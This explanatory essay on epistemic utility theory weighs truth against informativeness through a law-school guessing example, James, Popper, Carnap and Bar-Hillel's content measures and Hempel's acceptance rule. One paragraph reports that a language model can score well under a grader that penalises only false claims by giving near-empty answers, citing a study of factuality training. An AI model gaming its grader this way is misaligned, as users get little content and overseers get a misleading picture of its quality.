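# The tradeoff between truth and informativeness in epistemic utility theory

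## Why truth alone favors empty answers

Epistemic utility theory is a branch of philosophy that applies decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, to beliefs and answers. Decision theorists usually ask which action is best when the outcome is uncertain, such as whether to carry an umbrella when it might rain. Epistemic utility theorists ask which belief to hold or which answer to give, and they count only what matters to inquiry, not the money, comfort or approval that a belief might bring.

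Truth cannot be all that matters to inquiry. Suppose someone asks where a student will go to law school. "He will go somewhere" is certain to be true but useless. A more useful answer has to rule out some possibilities, and one of those may turn out to be the case. Since the 1960s, philosophers have proposed several formal rules for weighing the gain in information against the risk of error, and these rules can yield different answers to the same question.

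### The law-school example

The example of the student comes from *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021), a paper about how people answer when they are unsure. Four law schools have accepted Latif, and he must choose one. We don't know his preferences, but we know that of earlier applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. Someone who knows only this might reasonably adopt these numbers as credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities.

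A possibility is one complete way things might be, consistent with everything the person answering is sure of. A proposition is what a sentence claims, and philosophers commonly model it as the set of possibilities in which the claim is true. The proposition that Latif will go to Yale is the set of all possibilities in which he does, whether he lives on campus or commutes. It rules out every possibility outside that set.

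A tautology, such as "Latif will go to Yale or he will not," is true in every possibility and so rules out none. "He will go to one of the four" is not strictly a tautology, since he could give up law and become a carpenter. But in the example it is already settled that he will enroll at one of the four, so the sentence rules out nothing that was still open. Whether an answer is empty depends on what people already know, and someone who had not heard which schools accepted him would learn a good deal from the same sentence.

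Dorst and Mandelkern follow a standard treatment in linguistics and model a question as a partition of the open possibilities, meaning a set of answers that exclude one another and together cover every case. "Where will Latif go?" has four such answers, one for each school. Each is a complete answer because it settles the question. A partial answer joins complete answers with "or", as in "Yale or Harvard". This gives fifteen possible answers: four single schools, six pairs, four trios and "one of the four". "Yale, and it is cold in London today" is not among them because it adds something nobody asked about.

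We can compare the answers by their expected utility. To calculate it, we multiply an answer's value in each possible case by our credence in that case, then add the results. Suppose only truth counts, so that every true answer has a value of 1 and every false answer has a value of 0. "Yale" then has an expected utility of 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 0, or 0.38. "Yale or Harvard" is true if he goes to either school, so its expected utility is 0.68. Under this scheme, an answer's expected utility equals its probability.

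| Answer | Schools left open | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 4 | 100% |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 3 | 88% |
| Yale, Stanford or NYU | 3 | 70% |
| Yale or Harvard | 2 | 68% |
| Not Yale | 3 | 62% |
| Yale | 1 | 38% |

"One of the four" is the only answer with the highest possible score, as long as every school has some chance, however small. Adding a school to an answer adds that school's probability to the score and takes nothing away. Even if Yale had a 97% chance, "Yale" would score lower than "one of the four."

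Ranking by probability also misorders answers below the top. Dorst and Mandelkern point out that "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses, while "not Yale" and "Yale, Stanford or NYU" are strange ones. Yet "not Yale" is more probable than "Yale" (62% to 38%), and "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard". "Yale" ranks eleventh out of fifteen answers.

Requiring only that an answer be likely enough, say above 50% or above 95%, removes the pressure to say as little as possible, but it still allows the empty answer. If an answer clears a threshold, every weaker answer clears it too, so a threshold never rules out an answer for saying too little.

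It can still be rational to stop at "one of the four". Dorst and Mandelkern regard it as a permissible guess, though an odd thing to say aloud, because someone who settles on it is only declining to go beyond what they are sure of. In their theory, it is the best answer for someone who doesn't value informativeness. The objection to using truth as the only standard is that this kind of answer would then be best for everyone, on every question, whatever the evidence.

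### James's two commands

Caring about truth can mean wanting to hold no false beliefs or wanting to find out what is true. The point system above depends only on whether the answer given is false. The American philosopher William James distinguished these two aims in the 1890s in *The Will to Believe*, where he gave would-be knowers two commands, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!", and insisted that they are separate laws. Rejecting a falsehood is seldom enough to arrive at the truth. Someone who correctly rejects "Yale" may come to believe "Stanford" when the truth is "Harvard", or may end up with no belief about the matter.

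James was replying to the English mathematician William Clifford, who had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James read this as an instruction to suspend judgment forever rather than risk believing something false, and he compared it to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. The comparison is a little unfair, since Clifford's rule allows belief once the evidence is sufficient. But James was right that anyone who sets a standard of evidence has already decided how much error matters compared with ignorance. He thought temperament had to settle that decision, since evidence could not. He still thought it wise to wait on most scientific questions, where nothing forces a choice.

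The commands to gain true beliefs and to avoid false ones each lead to absurd results when followed alone. As Skipper points out in *Belief Gambles in Epistemic Decision Theory*, the surest way to gain true beliefs is to believe anything, however improbable, while the surest way to avoid false ones is to believe nothing, however probable. Richard Pettigrew, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), represents the two commands with two numbers. Each true belief adds a reward R to the value of a set of beliefs, each false belief subtracts a penalty W, and suspending judgment on a proposition adds zero.

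For someone who obeys only "Believe truth!", W is zero. Whichever school Latif chooses, exactly eight of the fifteen answers will be true, so a person who believes all fifteen is certain to score 8R. No other set of beliefs about the question can do better. Yet these beliefs are inconsistent, since they include that Latif will go to Yale, that he will go to Harvard, and that he will not go to Yale.

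Someone who obeys only "Shun error!" places no value on true beliefs, so R is zero. Every belief short of certainty then has a negative expected value. Even "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", which is 88% likely to be true, has an expected value of −0.12W. The best total this person can expect is zero, which they get by believing nothing, or nothing beyond "one of the four".

Credulity can beat suspending judgment even when errors are penalized. In *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, a 2015 essay, Pettigrew considers a person with opinions about just one claim and its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so believing both always yields R − W. If R is larger than W, this is certain to score higher than suspending judgment on both. Within this scheme, then, suspending judgment beats believing a contradiction only if a person minds being wrong more than they value being right (W larger than R).

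A sensible balance of R and W does not also rule out the empty answer, at least when a person may give only one answer, as is usual when replying to a question. An answer with probability p has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, or p(R + W) − W, which rises with p for any positive R and W. The most probable answer is therefore again the best, and that is "one of the four", which is guaranteed to earn R.

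The problem is that a true "one of the four" gets the same reward as a true "Yale". James's first command, on any natural reading, was to know the truth about the question at hand, and someone who can only say "one of the four" does not know where Latif is going. If the reward for a true answer is to reflect this, it has to grow with the answer's content, meaning how much the answer rules out. Content can be measured in more than one way.

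### Coarse, vague and hedged answers

Most people would call "He will go somewhere" a vague answer. But "vague" has several meanings in everyday speech, and a rule that addresses one may not address the others.

An answer is coarse when its truth conditions are clear and it rules out little. "Yale, Harvard or NYU" is coarse because it is clearly false if Latif goes to Stanford and clearly true otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls this property generality and notes that "vague" can ordinarily mean abnormally general. A general answer can still be useful. Someone who cannot remember the number of the weather channel can say that it is "forty-something", which is less likely to be wrong than "forty-three" and saves searching every channel.

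Philosophers usually reserve "vague" for a different property, that of having borderline cases. A man 1.8 meters tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more precisely won't settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1902 definition by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called a proposition vague when it is uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible state of things as excluded or allowed, and this uncertainty comes from the speaker's unsettled habits of language rather than the listener's ignorance.

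"Somewhere near New York" is a vague answer about Latif. It allows NYU and excludes Stanford, but Yale is a borderline case. Yale is in New Haven, about two hours away by train, and knowing the distance doesn't settle whether that is near. Vague answers are often coarse too, but an answer can be one without the other. "Prime number" is coarse because it covers infinitely many numbers, yet it has no borderline cases. "At about noon" is vague but still excludes most of the day.

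A hedge marks uncertainty without changing the claim. In *Hedged testimony*, Peter van Elswyk compares two replies to the question of which dog splooted (flopped down on its belly): "The corgi splooted" and "I think the corgi splooted". Both give the same answer, but the speaker who adds "I think" offers it less forcefully. Similarly, "I think he will go to Yale" rules out Harvard, Stanford and NYU just as "Yale" does, but the speaker takes less responsibility for being right.

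The differences show once Latif has chosen. If he goes to Yale, "Yale, Harvard or NYU" was true, and so was the hedging speaker's claim, but whether he went somewhere near New York has no settled answer. If he goes to Stanford, all three speakers put forward something false, though the one who said "I think" can fairly expect milder criticism.

The classical theories, which Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi developed in the 1960s, score coarse answers. Dorst and Mandelkern build on Levi's theory. All of these theories start from a definite list of the possibilities that an answer excludes, so they can score a vague answer only after someone has decided exactly what it excludes. That decision may matter a good deal. "Somewhere near New York" has a probability of 12% if New Haven is too far away and 50% if it is close enough. These theories also can't distinguish a hedged answer from an unhedged one,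 because "Yale" and "I think Yale" exclude the same three schools. Scoring the uncertainty that a hedge conveys requires a different kind of rule, one that applies to credences.

A language model can score well by giving empty answers if its grader penalizes only false claims, or only contradictions between its answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training a model to be factual. The method whose biographies had the highest share of supported claims produced one-sentence answers with an average of 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12 for the model without that training.

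## Measuring how much an answer says

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1959) held that the more a statement rules out, the more informative it is about the world. "Yale" is therefore more informative about Latif than "Yale or Harvard", and "one of the four" adds no information because it rules out none of them. Popper had physical theories in mind, but the idea works for any claim with clear truth conditions.

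### Theories that forbid nothing

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, traces the idea to Vienna in 1919. Friends of his admired Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology" because these theories could explain whatever happened. Popper came to see this as their weakness. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save a child. A Freudian can attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, the redirection of an impulse toward something worthier. An Adlerian can attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behavior that either theory would fail to fit, so he thought that fitting the evidence did not support them. Einstein's theory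 of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and Arthur Eddington's expedition of 1919 could have refuted it by finding no such shift.

In Popper's account, Marxism's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out to be false. The theory lost its content when Marx's followers reinterpreted both it and the evidence to make them agree. Astrologers' predictions are vague from the start, so hardly anything could contradict them. Popper's remedy was to agree in advance on which observations would count as a refutation. The answer "somewhere near New York" needs the same precaution. If the speaker can wait until Latif has enrolled at Yale to decide whether New Haven counts as near New York, then Latif's choice of Yale could never have made the answer false.

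Some reinterpretations are legitimate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, scientists always test a theory together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction may mean that a measurement was wrong rather than the theory. Popper admitted that no refutation is conclusive, because a defender can always question the experiment. This is partly why he judged a science by how its practitioners treat their theories as well as by the logical form of their claims.

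### Content and probability

Popper's main argument about content uses two weather forecasts, "It will rain on Friday" and "It will be fine on Saturday". The forecast that joins them with "and" says more than either one. A wet Saturday would refute the joint forecast but not the one about Friday. The joint forecast is also less likely to be true. If rain on Friday has a probability of 50%, fine weather on Saturday has a probability of 60%, and the two are independent, then the joint forecast has a probability of 30%. With Ct for content and p for probability, the general rule for any claims a and b is:

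Ct(a) ≤ Ct(a and b) ≥ Ct(b)

p(a) ≥ p(a and b) ≤ p(b)

Scientists want theories with more content. For example, Newton replaced the separate theories of Kepler and Galileo with a single theory that was open to more tests. Popper concluded that this aim is incompatible with aiming at high probability. An acquaintance suggested that he avoid sounding paradoxical by saying only that science aims at maximum content. Popper declined because he thought the prejudice in favor of high probability was so deep that he had to attack it openly.

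The two inequalities are beyond dispute, but they don't establish that a claim with a lot of content must be improbable. They compare a claim with a longer claim that includes it, on the same evidence, and show only that no claim can have both the most content and the highest probability. If Latif has signed a lease in New Haven, "Yale" may be 95% likely, even though it rules out three of the four schools.

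Popper thought improbable theories were worth testing, not that we should believe them. He considered a theory satisfactory only if it survived severe tests. He preferred a bold conjecture, even if it soon turned out to be false, to a string of dull truths, because people learn from the refutation. But someone who asks where Latif will go, and plans to act on the reply, may reasonably prefer the dull truth.

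Popper mostly avoided numbers when comparing claims. He ranked one claim above another only if it forbids everything the other forbids and more. "All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles" says more than "All planets move in circles", which covers fewer bodies. It also says more than "All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses", which is less precise because a circle is only one kind of ellipse. But this test does not rank the claim about planets against the claim about ellipses, since each forbids something the other allows.

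Popper's test also fails to rank many answers about Latif. "Yale" rules out Harvard and "Harvard or Stanford" rules out Yale, so neither answer rules out everything the other does. The fifteen possible answers form 105 pairs, and the test leaves 55 of them unranked. Anyone who wants to weigh content against the risk of error needs a number for each answer's content.

### The measures cont and inf

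In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the logicians Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed two such numbers. Engineers already had a mathematical theory of information, but it measured how rare a signal was and deliberately left out what the signal meant. Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted to measure meaning. They illustrated their method with a census of three people that records only whether each person is male or female and young or old. Each person can be one of four types, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. "The first person is a young man and the second is a young woman" leaves four results open, one for each type the third person could be. It excludes the other 60, which make up its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* likewise defines a sentence's content as the set of possibilities in which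 it is false.

To get from a set to a number, Carnap and Bar-Hillel give each possible result a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The logical probability of a claim h, or m(h), is the total weight of the results in which h is true. These weights are supposed to be in place before any evidence comes in, so m(h) is not the same as anyone's credence in h. The two measures are:

cont(h) = 1 − m(h)

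inf(h) = −log₂ m(h)

The first, cont, is the total weight of the possibilities the claim excludes. The second, inf, is measured in bits, with one bit for each halving of the possibilities. If each of the four schools has a weight of 1/4, then "Yale" has a cont of 0.75 and an inf of 2 bits, because halving four schools twice leaves one. "Yale or Harvard" has a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit. "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" has a cont of 0.25 and an inf of 0.415 bits.

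Both measures fall as m rises, so they always put answers in the same order, but they space them differently. Suppose someone asks for a woman's birthday, and all 365 days have equal weight. "In the first half of the year" has a cont of 0.50, "in March" has 0.92 and "on March 14" has 0.997. Going from the half-year to the month adds about five times as much cont as going from the month to the day. The inf values are 1.0, 3.6 and 8.5 bits, so going from the month to the day adds nearly twice as much inf as going from the half-year to the month. A person who used cont would therefore see little reason to risk naming the day, but might see good reason if they used inf.

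The measures also add up differently. "Not Stanford" and "not NYU" exclude different schools. Each has a cont of 0.25, and together they amount to "Yale or Harvard", with a cont of 0.5. Their bits don't add up, since 0.415 twice is less than 1. "Yale or Harvard" and "Yale or Stanford" are independent under equal weights, because learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Each has 1 bit, and together they amount to "Yale", with 2 bits. Their conts don't add up, because both answers exclude NYU and the exclusion counts only once. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found both kinds of additivity natural. They saw that no single measure could have both and concluded that people have at least two notions of an amount of information.

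For a long answer made up of independent facts, inf seems the better choice. If each fact has a logical probability of one half, the first adds 0.5 to cont, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and after ten facts cont can barely rise further. Inf rises by one bit with each fact, however many came before it. Oddly, though, two claims can have far more bits together than they have separately in total. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagine an object that could be any of 64 types. One claim narrows it to 32 types and another narrows it to 32, and only one type is in both sets. Each claim has 1 bit, but together they identify the type and have 6 bits.

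### Content relative to a question

Dorst and Mandelkern start from the question instead of a language. They measure an answer's content by the share of complete answers it rules out, which is 3/4 for "Yale" and 1/2 for "Yale or Harvard". If all the complete answers have equal logical probability, this share equals cont for every answer built from them. The two measures differ when an answer includes information the question doesn't ask for. The table below gives each school a weight of 1/4 and assumes that London is as likely to be cold as not, wherever Latif goes.

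| Answer | m | cont | inf (bits) | Share of complete answers ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.415 | 0.25 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yale | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Yale, and it is cold in London | 0.125 | 0.875 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Yale and not Yale | 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The share doesn't depend on how likely the complete answers are. If we used our credences as the weights, "NYU" would have 3.06 bits and "Yale" 1.40, because NYU would be more surprising. Dorst and Mandelkern grant that "NYU" is more informative in one sense, but they think the sense that matters for guessing is one in which both answers are equally informative because both settle the question.

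They also reject measures based on how much an answer would improve a listener's credences. If everyone knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, hearing someone guess "heads" or "tails" won't change anybody's credence, so such a measure would treat the two guesses alike, even though "heads" is plainly better. This is a good objection to measuring an answer by its effect on listeners, but it has less force against inf, which depends on what the answer excludes, whether or not anyone believes it.

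Ignoring probability also has a drawback, because the share of complete answers ruled out is then a sensible measure only if the list of complete answers is sensible. Suppose Latif could attend any of 200 law schools, but the 196 that have not accepted him have a combined chance of only 1%. "One of the four" then rules out 98% of the complete answers and is 99% likely to be true. It scores almost as high as possible for content by excluding schools that nobody took seriously. If the answers were weighted by credence, its cont would be just 0.01.

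### Why contradictions have the most content

By all three measures, a contradiction has the most content, even though it cannot be true. "Yale and not Yale" excludes every school, so it has a cont of 1, a share of 1 and infinitely many bits. Philosophers call this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. Carnap and Bar-Hillel noticed it and accepted it. They meant their measures to apply to false sentences as well as true ones, and they described a contradiction as "too informative to be true." Popper had already proposed a similar scale, with tautologies at 0 and contradictions at 1, and he required scientific claims to fall strictly between them.

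Luciano Floridi thinks it is a mistake to separate information from truth. In his theory, false content is not information, and a statement is less informative the further it departs from the actual situation, either by being inaccurate or by being empty. Contradictions are the most inaccurate statements and tautologies the emptiest, so both have zero informativeness.

This removes the paradox, but the result no longer measures an answer's content. The informativeness of "Yale" would depend on where Latif enrolled, so someone choosing an answer beforehand could not work it out from the answer alone. To weigh content against the risk of error, it is simpler to measure the two separately. A contradiction has a probability of zero, so a rule that rewards content only in true answers will never reward one. The paradox is a serious problem only for rules that also reward the content of false answers.

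### Padding an answer with irrelevant detail

Adding "and it is cold in London" to "Yale" raises cont from 0.75 to 0.875 and inf from 2 bits to 3. Any further fact that was not already certain would raise both numbers, even if nobody had asked about it. Popper saw that content alone was not enough. A judge who asks a witness for "the whole truth" wants the relevant truth, and a witness who wanders off the subject is unsatisfactory even if every word is true. He thought relevance could be analyzed objectively, but only in relation to a problem someone wants to solve.

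Popper's earlier book distinguishes logical content from empirical content, which helps a little. Adding an untestable metaphysical claim to a theory gives it more logical consequences, but the theory forbids no more observations, so its empirical content stays the same. This deals with "Yale, and the universe has a purpose" but not with an added claim about the weather in London, because that claim is testable.

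A similar problem arises in theories of evidence. On one simple account, an observation supports any hypothesis that implies it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Mercury's unusual orbit would then support general relativity, but it would equally support the claim that general relativity is true and that there is life on Mars.

On Dorst and Mandelkern's measure, adding the London weather doesn't make an answer more informative. "Yale, and it is cold in London" rules out Harvard, Stanford and NYU, just as "Yale" does, but the addition lowers the answer's probability from 38% to 19% if London is as likely to be cold as not. Adding an unrelated claim with "or" makes the answer less informative. "Yale, or he has a birthmark on his left toe" rules out no school, since Latif could have the birthmark wherever he goes. It is no more informative than "one of the four", and unlike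 that answer it might be false. Any answer that includes an unrelated claim can be replaced by one that joins with "or" all the complete answers it leaves open. The replacement rules out the same share of complete answers and is more probable.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel could reply that they never set out to measure relevance, and that London's weather is information whether or not anyone wants it. Their measure of relative content does account for what a listener already knows. It is the amount a claim adds to the content of the listener's existing knowledge, so a listener who knows that London is cold gains nothing from hearing it again. But a new fact's relative content is not reduced when the fact is about the wrong subject.

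Some additions are welcome, as in "Latif will go to Yale, and I'm sure he'll love it!" Dorst and Mandelkern explain that listeners readily take the speaker to be answering a slightly larger question, "Where will Latif go, and will he like it?" That question has eight complete answers. "Yale" rules out six of them, and "Yale, and he'll love it" rules out seven, so the extra detail now counts. Listeners don't make the same allowance for London's weather because it has too little to do with the original question. This seems right, but the measure doesn't determine what is relevant, so someone has to judge that when choosing the question.

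### Dependence on the language or question

The choice of question can affect how informative even a simple answer is. Suppose the list of complete answers splits "Yale" into "Yale, living on campus" and "Yale, living elsewhere" but doesn't divide the other schools. Of the five complete answers there are now, "Yale" rules out three, or 60%, while "Harvard" rules out four, or 80%.

Cont and inf have the same weakness, because their weights depend on how a language divides up the possibilities. If the language distinguishes four schools, weighted equally, "Yale" has a cont of 0.75. If it distinguishes only "Yale" and "elsewhere", also weighted equally, its cont is 0.5.

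Even with a fixed language, we have to choose how to weight the possible results. In the census example, giving all 64 results equal weight means that "All three people are male" has an m of 1/8 and a cont of 0.875. But under these weights, finding that the first two people are male would be no evidence about the third. For ordinary science, Carnap and Bar-Hillel prefer weights that allow observed cases to count as evidence about unobserved ones. Such weights make it more likely that the three people are alike, so the same sentence has an m above 1/8 and a cont below 0.875.

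Carnap hoped to construct a logical probability from the form of sentences alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this attempt a failure and cites a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue, so a rule that considers only the form of sentences gives no reason to prefer "All emeralds are green" to "All emeralds are grue". Most later philosophers of evidence replaced logical probability with a person's credences. Content measured this way varies from person to person. For example, the answer "Yale" is more informative to someone who expected Harvard than to someone who expected Yale.

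Popper doubted that any scale of informativeness for all statements could be purely logical. "All adult men are over three feet tall" is more informative than "All adult men are over two feet tall", but how much more depends on how one chooses to measure differences in height, which logic does not determine.

Dorst and Mandelkern consider it a strength that the measure depends on the question. "Not Yale" is a poor answer to "Where will Latif go?" because it rules out only one of four complete answers, but it completely answers "Will Latif go to Yale?" A measure that assigned it the same content in both conversations would not reflect this difference.

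This defense works well when the question makes clear what would count as a complete answer. "When is her birthday?" does not make this fully clear, because the person asking may need the exact day or may only want to know which month to keep free. If the complete answers are the twelve months, "March" and "March 14" both rule out eleven of them, so the extra precision adds nothing. If they are the 365 days, "March" rules out 92% and "March 14" rules out 99.7%. Calculating the share of answers ruled out therefore requires first deciding how precise a complete answer needs to be.

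## Hempel's utility for accepting a single hypothesis

Once we can measure an answer's content, we can weigh it against the risk that the answer is false. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel made an early attempt to do this in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), a long essay on scientific explanation. Near the end, he asks when strong but inconclusive evidence makes it rational to believe a hypothesis. His answer uses what he called epistemic utility, which counts only truth and content.

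Hempel represents scientific knowledge at a given time as a set, K, of all the statements that scientists accept as presumably true. Some statements enter K directly, as when an observer notes the color of a bird, and others enter because statements already in K support them. Scientists remove a statement from K if it turns out to be false. Hempel requires K to be consistent and to contain every logical consequence of its members, because anyone who takes some statements to be true is committed to whatever follows from them.

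Suppose that K supports a new hypothesis, h, without implying it. Scientists can accept h, which adds it to K, reject h, which for Hempel means adding its negation, or suspend judgment, which leaves K as it is. According to decision theory, they should choose the option with the highest expected utility, but they first need to assign utilities to adding a new truth to K and to adding a new falsehood.

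### The dispute between Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, had argued that these values are partly moral. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought this applied to all of science. He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in those terms.

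Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a reply he wrote at Hempel's suggestion, reversed this argument. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis means weighing how serious a mistake would be, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, but how serious a mistake would be depends on how the vaccine is used. The strictest standard that any use requires would be wrong for all the other uses, and a scientific law has far more uses than a batch of vaccine. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should supply probabilities and leave the doctor and the vet to make their own decisions.

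Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He objected that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 90% has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view. He also conceded that his view did not resemble science as we know it, since books on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities to them. In *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction* (1981), Hempel added that scientists must at least accept the evidence from which they calculate their probabilities.

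Hempel agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis involves values, and with Jeffrey that the moral seriousness of a mistake depends on how the hypothesis is used. He therefore treated adding h to K as an action separate from any use of h. The purpose of this action is to increase knowledge, so its value should depend only on what it contributes to knowledge.

An example from Hempel's later paper shows why the two kinds of value need separating. A drug company has tested a sample of tablets, and the probability that the whole batch is safe and effective is 75%. Releasing a good batch has a utility of 200, and releasing a bad one has a utility of −1,000. Withholding a good batch has a utility of −60, and withholding a bad one has a utility of 300. The expected utility of releasing the tablets is 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 1,000, or −100 (Hempel's paper has −150, an arithmetic error). The expected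 utility of withholding them is −45 + 75, or 30. The company should therefore withhold the tablets even though they are probably good, but this gives no one a reason to believe that they are bad.

### Why content cancels out

The value of adding h to K should depend on how much of h is new. K already includes the fact that Latif will enroll at one of the four law schools, so the only new content of "Yale" is that he won't go to Harvard, Stanford or NYU. If k is a single statement that sums up K, the new part of h is "h or not k", which is false only when k is true and h is false. Hempel writes m for the content of this new part. His m behaves like Carnap and Bar-Hillel's cont, not like their m, which stood for logical probability.

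Hempel then proposes that accepting h has a utility of m if h is true and −m if h is false, and that suspending judgment has a utility of zero. Let p be the probability of h given K, and let m′ be the new content of "not h". The expected utilities are:

Accept h: pm − (1 − p)m = m(2p − 1)

Reject h: (1 − p)m′ − pm′ = m′(1 − 2p)

Suspend judgment: 0

When p is above one half, accepting h has a positive expected utility and rejecting it has a negative one. When p is below one half, the signs are reversed. When p is exactly one half, all three options have an expected utility of zero. The best policy is therefore to accept any hypothesis that is more likely true than false and reject any that is more likely false than true.

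The content of a hypothesis, m, does not affect whether to accept it, because a larger m increases the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. As Hempel points out, this holds for any content measure and any theory of probability. It is a strange result for a utility designed to reward content, since hypotheses have to pass the same test however much content they have.

Hempel considered the rule "far too liberal" for pure science. A hypothesis with a probability of 51% would join the body of accepted knowledge, although most scientists would wait for more evidence. Suspending judgment would never be better than both accepting and rejecting the hypothesis.

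One could make the rule stricter by penalizing errors more heavily. If the penalty for accepting a false h is r times m, accepting h is worthwhile only when p is above r/(r + 1). With r at 19, the threshold is 95%, and scientists would suspend judgment on any hypothesis with a probability between 5% and 95%. But m still multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so it cancels out of the threshold.

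### The lottery paradox

The original rule already gives a contradiction in the law-school example. Each school has a probability below one half, so we should reject each one. The expected utilities of rejecting Yale, Harvard, Stanford and NYU are 0.06, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.19, all better than suspending judgment. K would then contain, for each school, the claim that Latif won't go there, along with the claim that he will go to one of the four.

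With a higher threshold, the contradiction still arises, but only with a longer list of possibilities. The philosopher Henry Kyburg imagined a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 99.9%, which seems high enough to accept. The same goes for every other ticket. But these claims together imply that no ticket will win, and we know that one will. This lottery paradox shows that three attractive principles conflict: accept whatever is probable enough, accept the consequences of what you accept, and never accept a contradiction. Hempel had already imposed the last two on K, and his utility implied the first. At a threshold of 95%, any fair lottery with more than twenty tickets produces the contradiction, and for every threshold below certainty, there is a lottery large enough to produce it.

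Hempel's 1962 essay contains a similar case. Ten flips of a fair coin can produce 1,024 different sequences. Each sequence has a more than 99.9% chance of not occurring, yet one of them must occur. Hempel used the example to show that evidence can strongly support each of many claims while ruling out that all of them are true. He did not apply it to his own rule in that essay, but in his 1981 paper he acknowledged that the rule leads to the lottery paradox.

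One possible defense is that, since Hempel required every decision to take account of everything in K, we should consider hypotheses one at a time and recalculate the probabilities whenever K grows. This prevents the contradiction, but it makes what we end up believing depend on the order in which we consider the schools. Suppose we begin with Yale and reject it because its probability is only 38%. Harvard then has a probability of 48%, so we reject that too. Stanford now has a probability of 62.5%, so we accept that Latif will go there, even though the probability of this was originally 20%. If we had begun by rejecting NYU and then Stanford, Yale would have reached 56%, and we would have accepted Yale.

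### Simplicity and explanatory power

Hempel kept the idea of epistemic utility but thought he had defined it too simply. In the 1962 essay he had already suggested that the value of a new hypothesis might also depend on whether it simplified K and helped to systematize the observations in K. He made the same criticism in 1981, arguing that simplicity and explanatory and predictive power also matter in science and that a theory of acceptance has to take them into account.

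By then Hempel doubted that anyone could define these qualities precisely. Newton's theory, for instance, owes much of its appeal to the range of phenomena it explains, from pendulums to comets. But to measure that range, we would have to decide what counts as one kind of phenomenon, such as whether the fall of a metal ball and the fall of a wooden one are different kinds. Hempel also accepted the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's observation that scientists agree on which qualities are desirable but not on how much weight to give each.

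A utility that rewarded explanatory power might keep some lottery claims out of K. "Ticket 17 will lose" explains nothing, so scientists could have a reason to leave it out. This doesn't help much with Latif, because "Yale" and "Harvard" are equally simple and neither is meant to explain anything, but people still want to know which answer to give. A more direct remedy is to choose one answer from all those available instead of judging each claim separately.

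### Choosing among several answers

Hempel compared a hypothesis only with its negation and with suspending judgment. If we apply his utility to all fifteen possible answers about Latif and choose the one with the highest expected utility, content matters again, because the answers have different values of m. The table shows the best answer of each size, with content measured as the share of schools ruled out.

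| Answer | Probability (p) | Content (m) | Expected utility, m(2p − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.75 | −0.18 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

"Yale, Harvard or Stanford" has a slightly higher expected utility than "Yale or Harvard". The empty answer is no longer the best, even though it is certain to be true. A more probable answer doesn't always have a higher expected utility. "Yale, Harvard or NYU" has a probability of 80%, but its expected utility is 0.15, less than that of "Yale or Harvard". A contradiction gets the worst possible score, −1, even though it has the most content.

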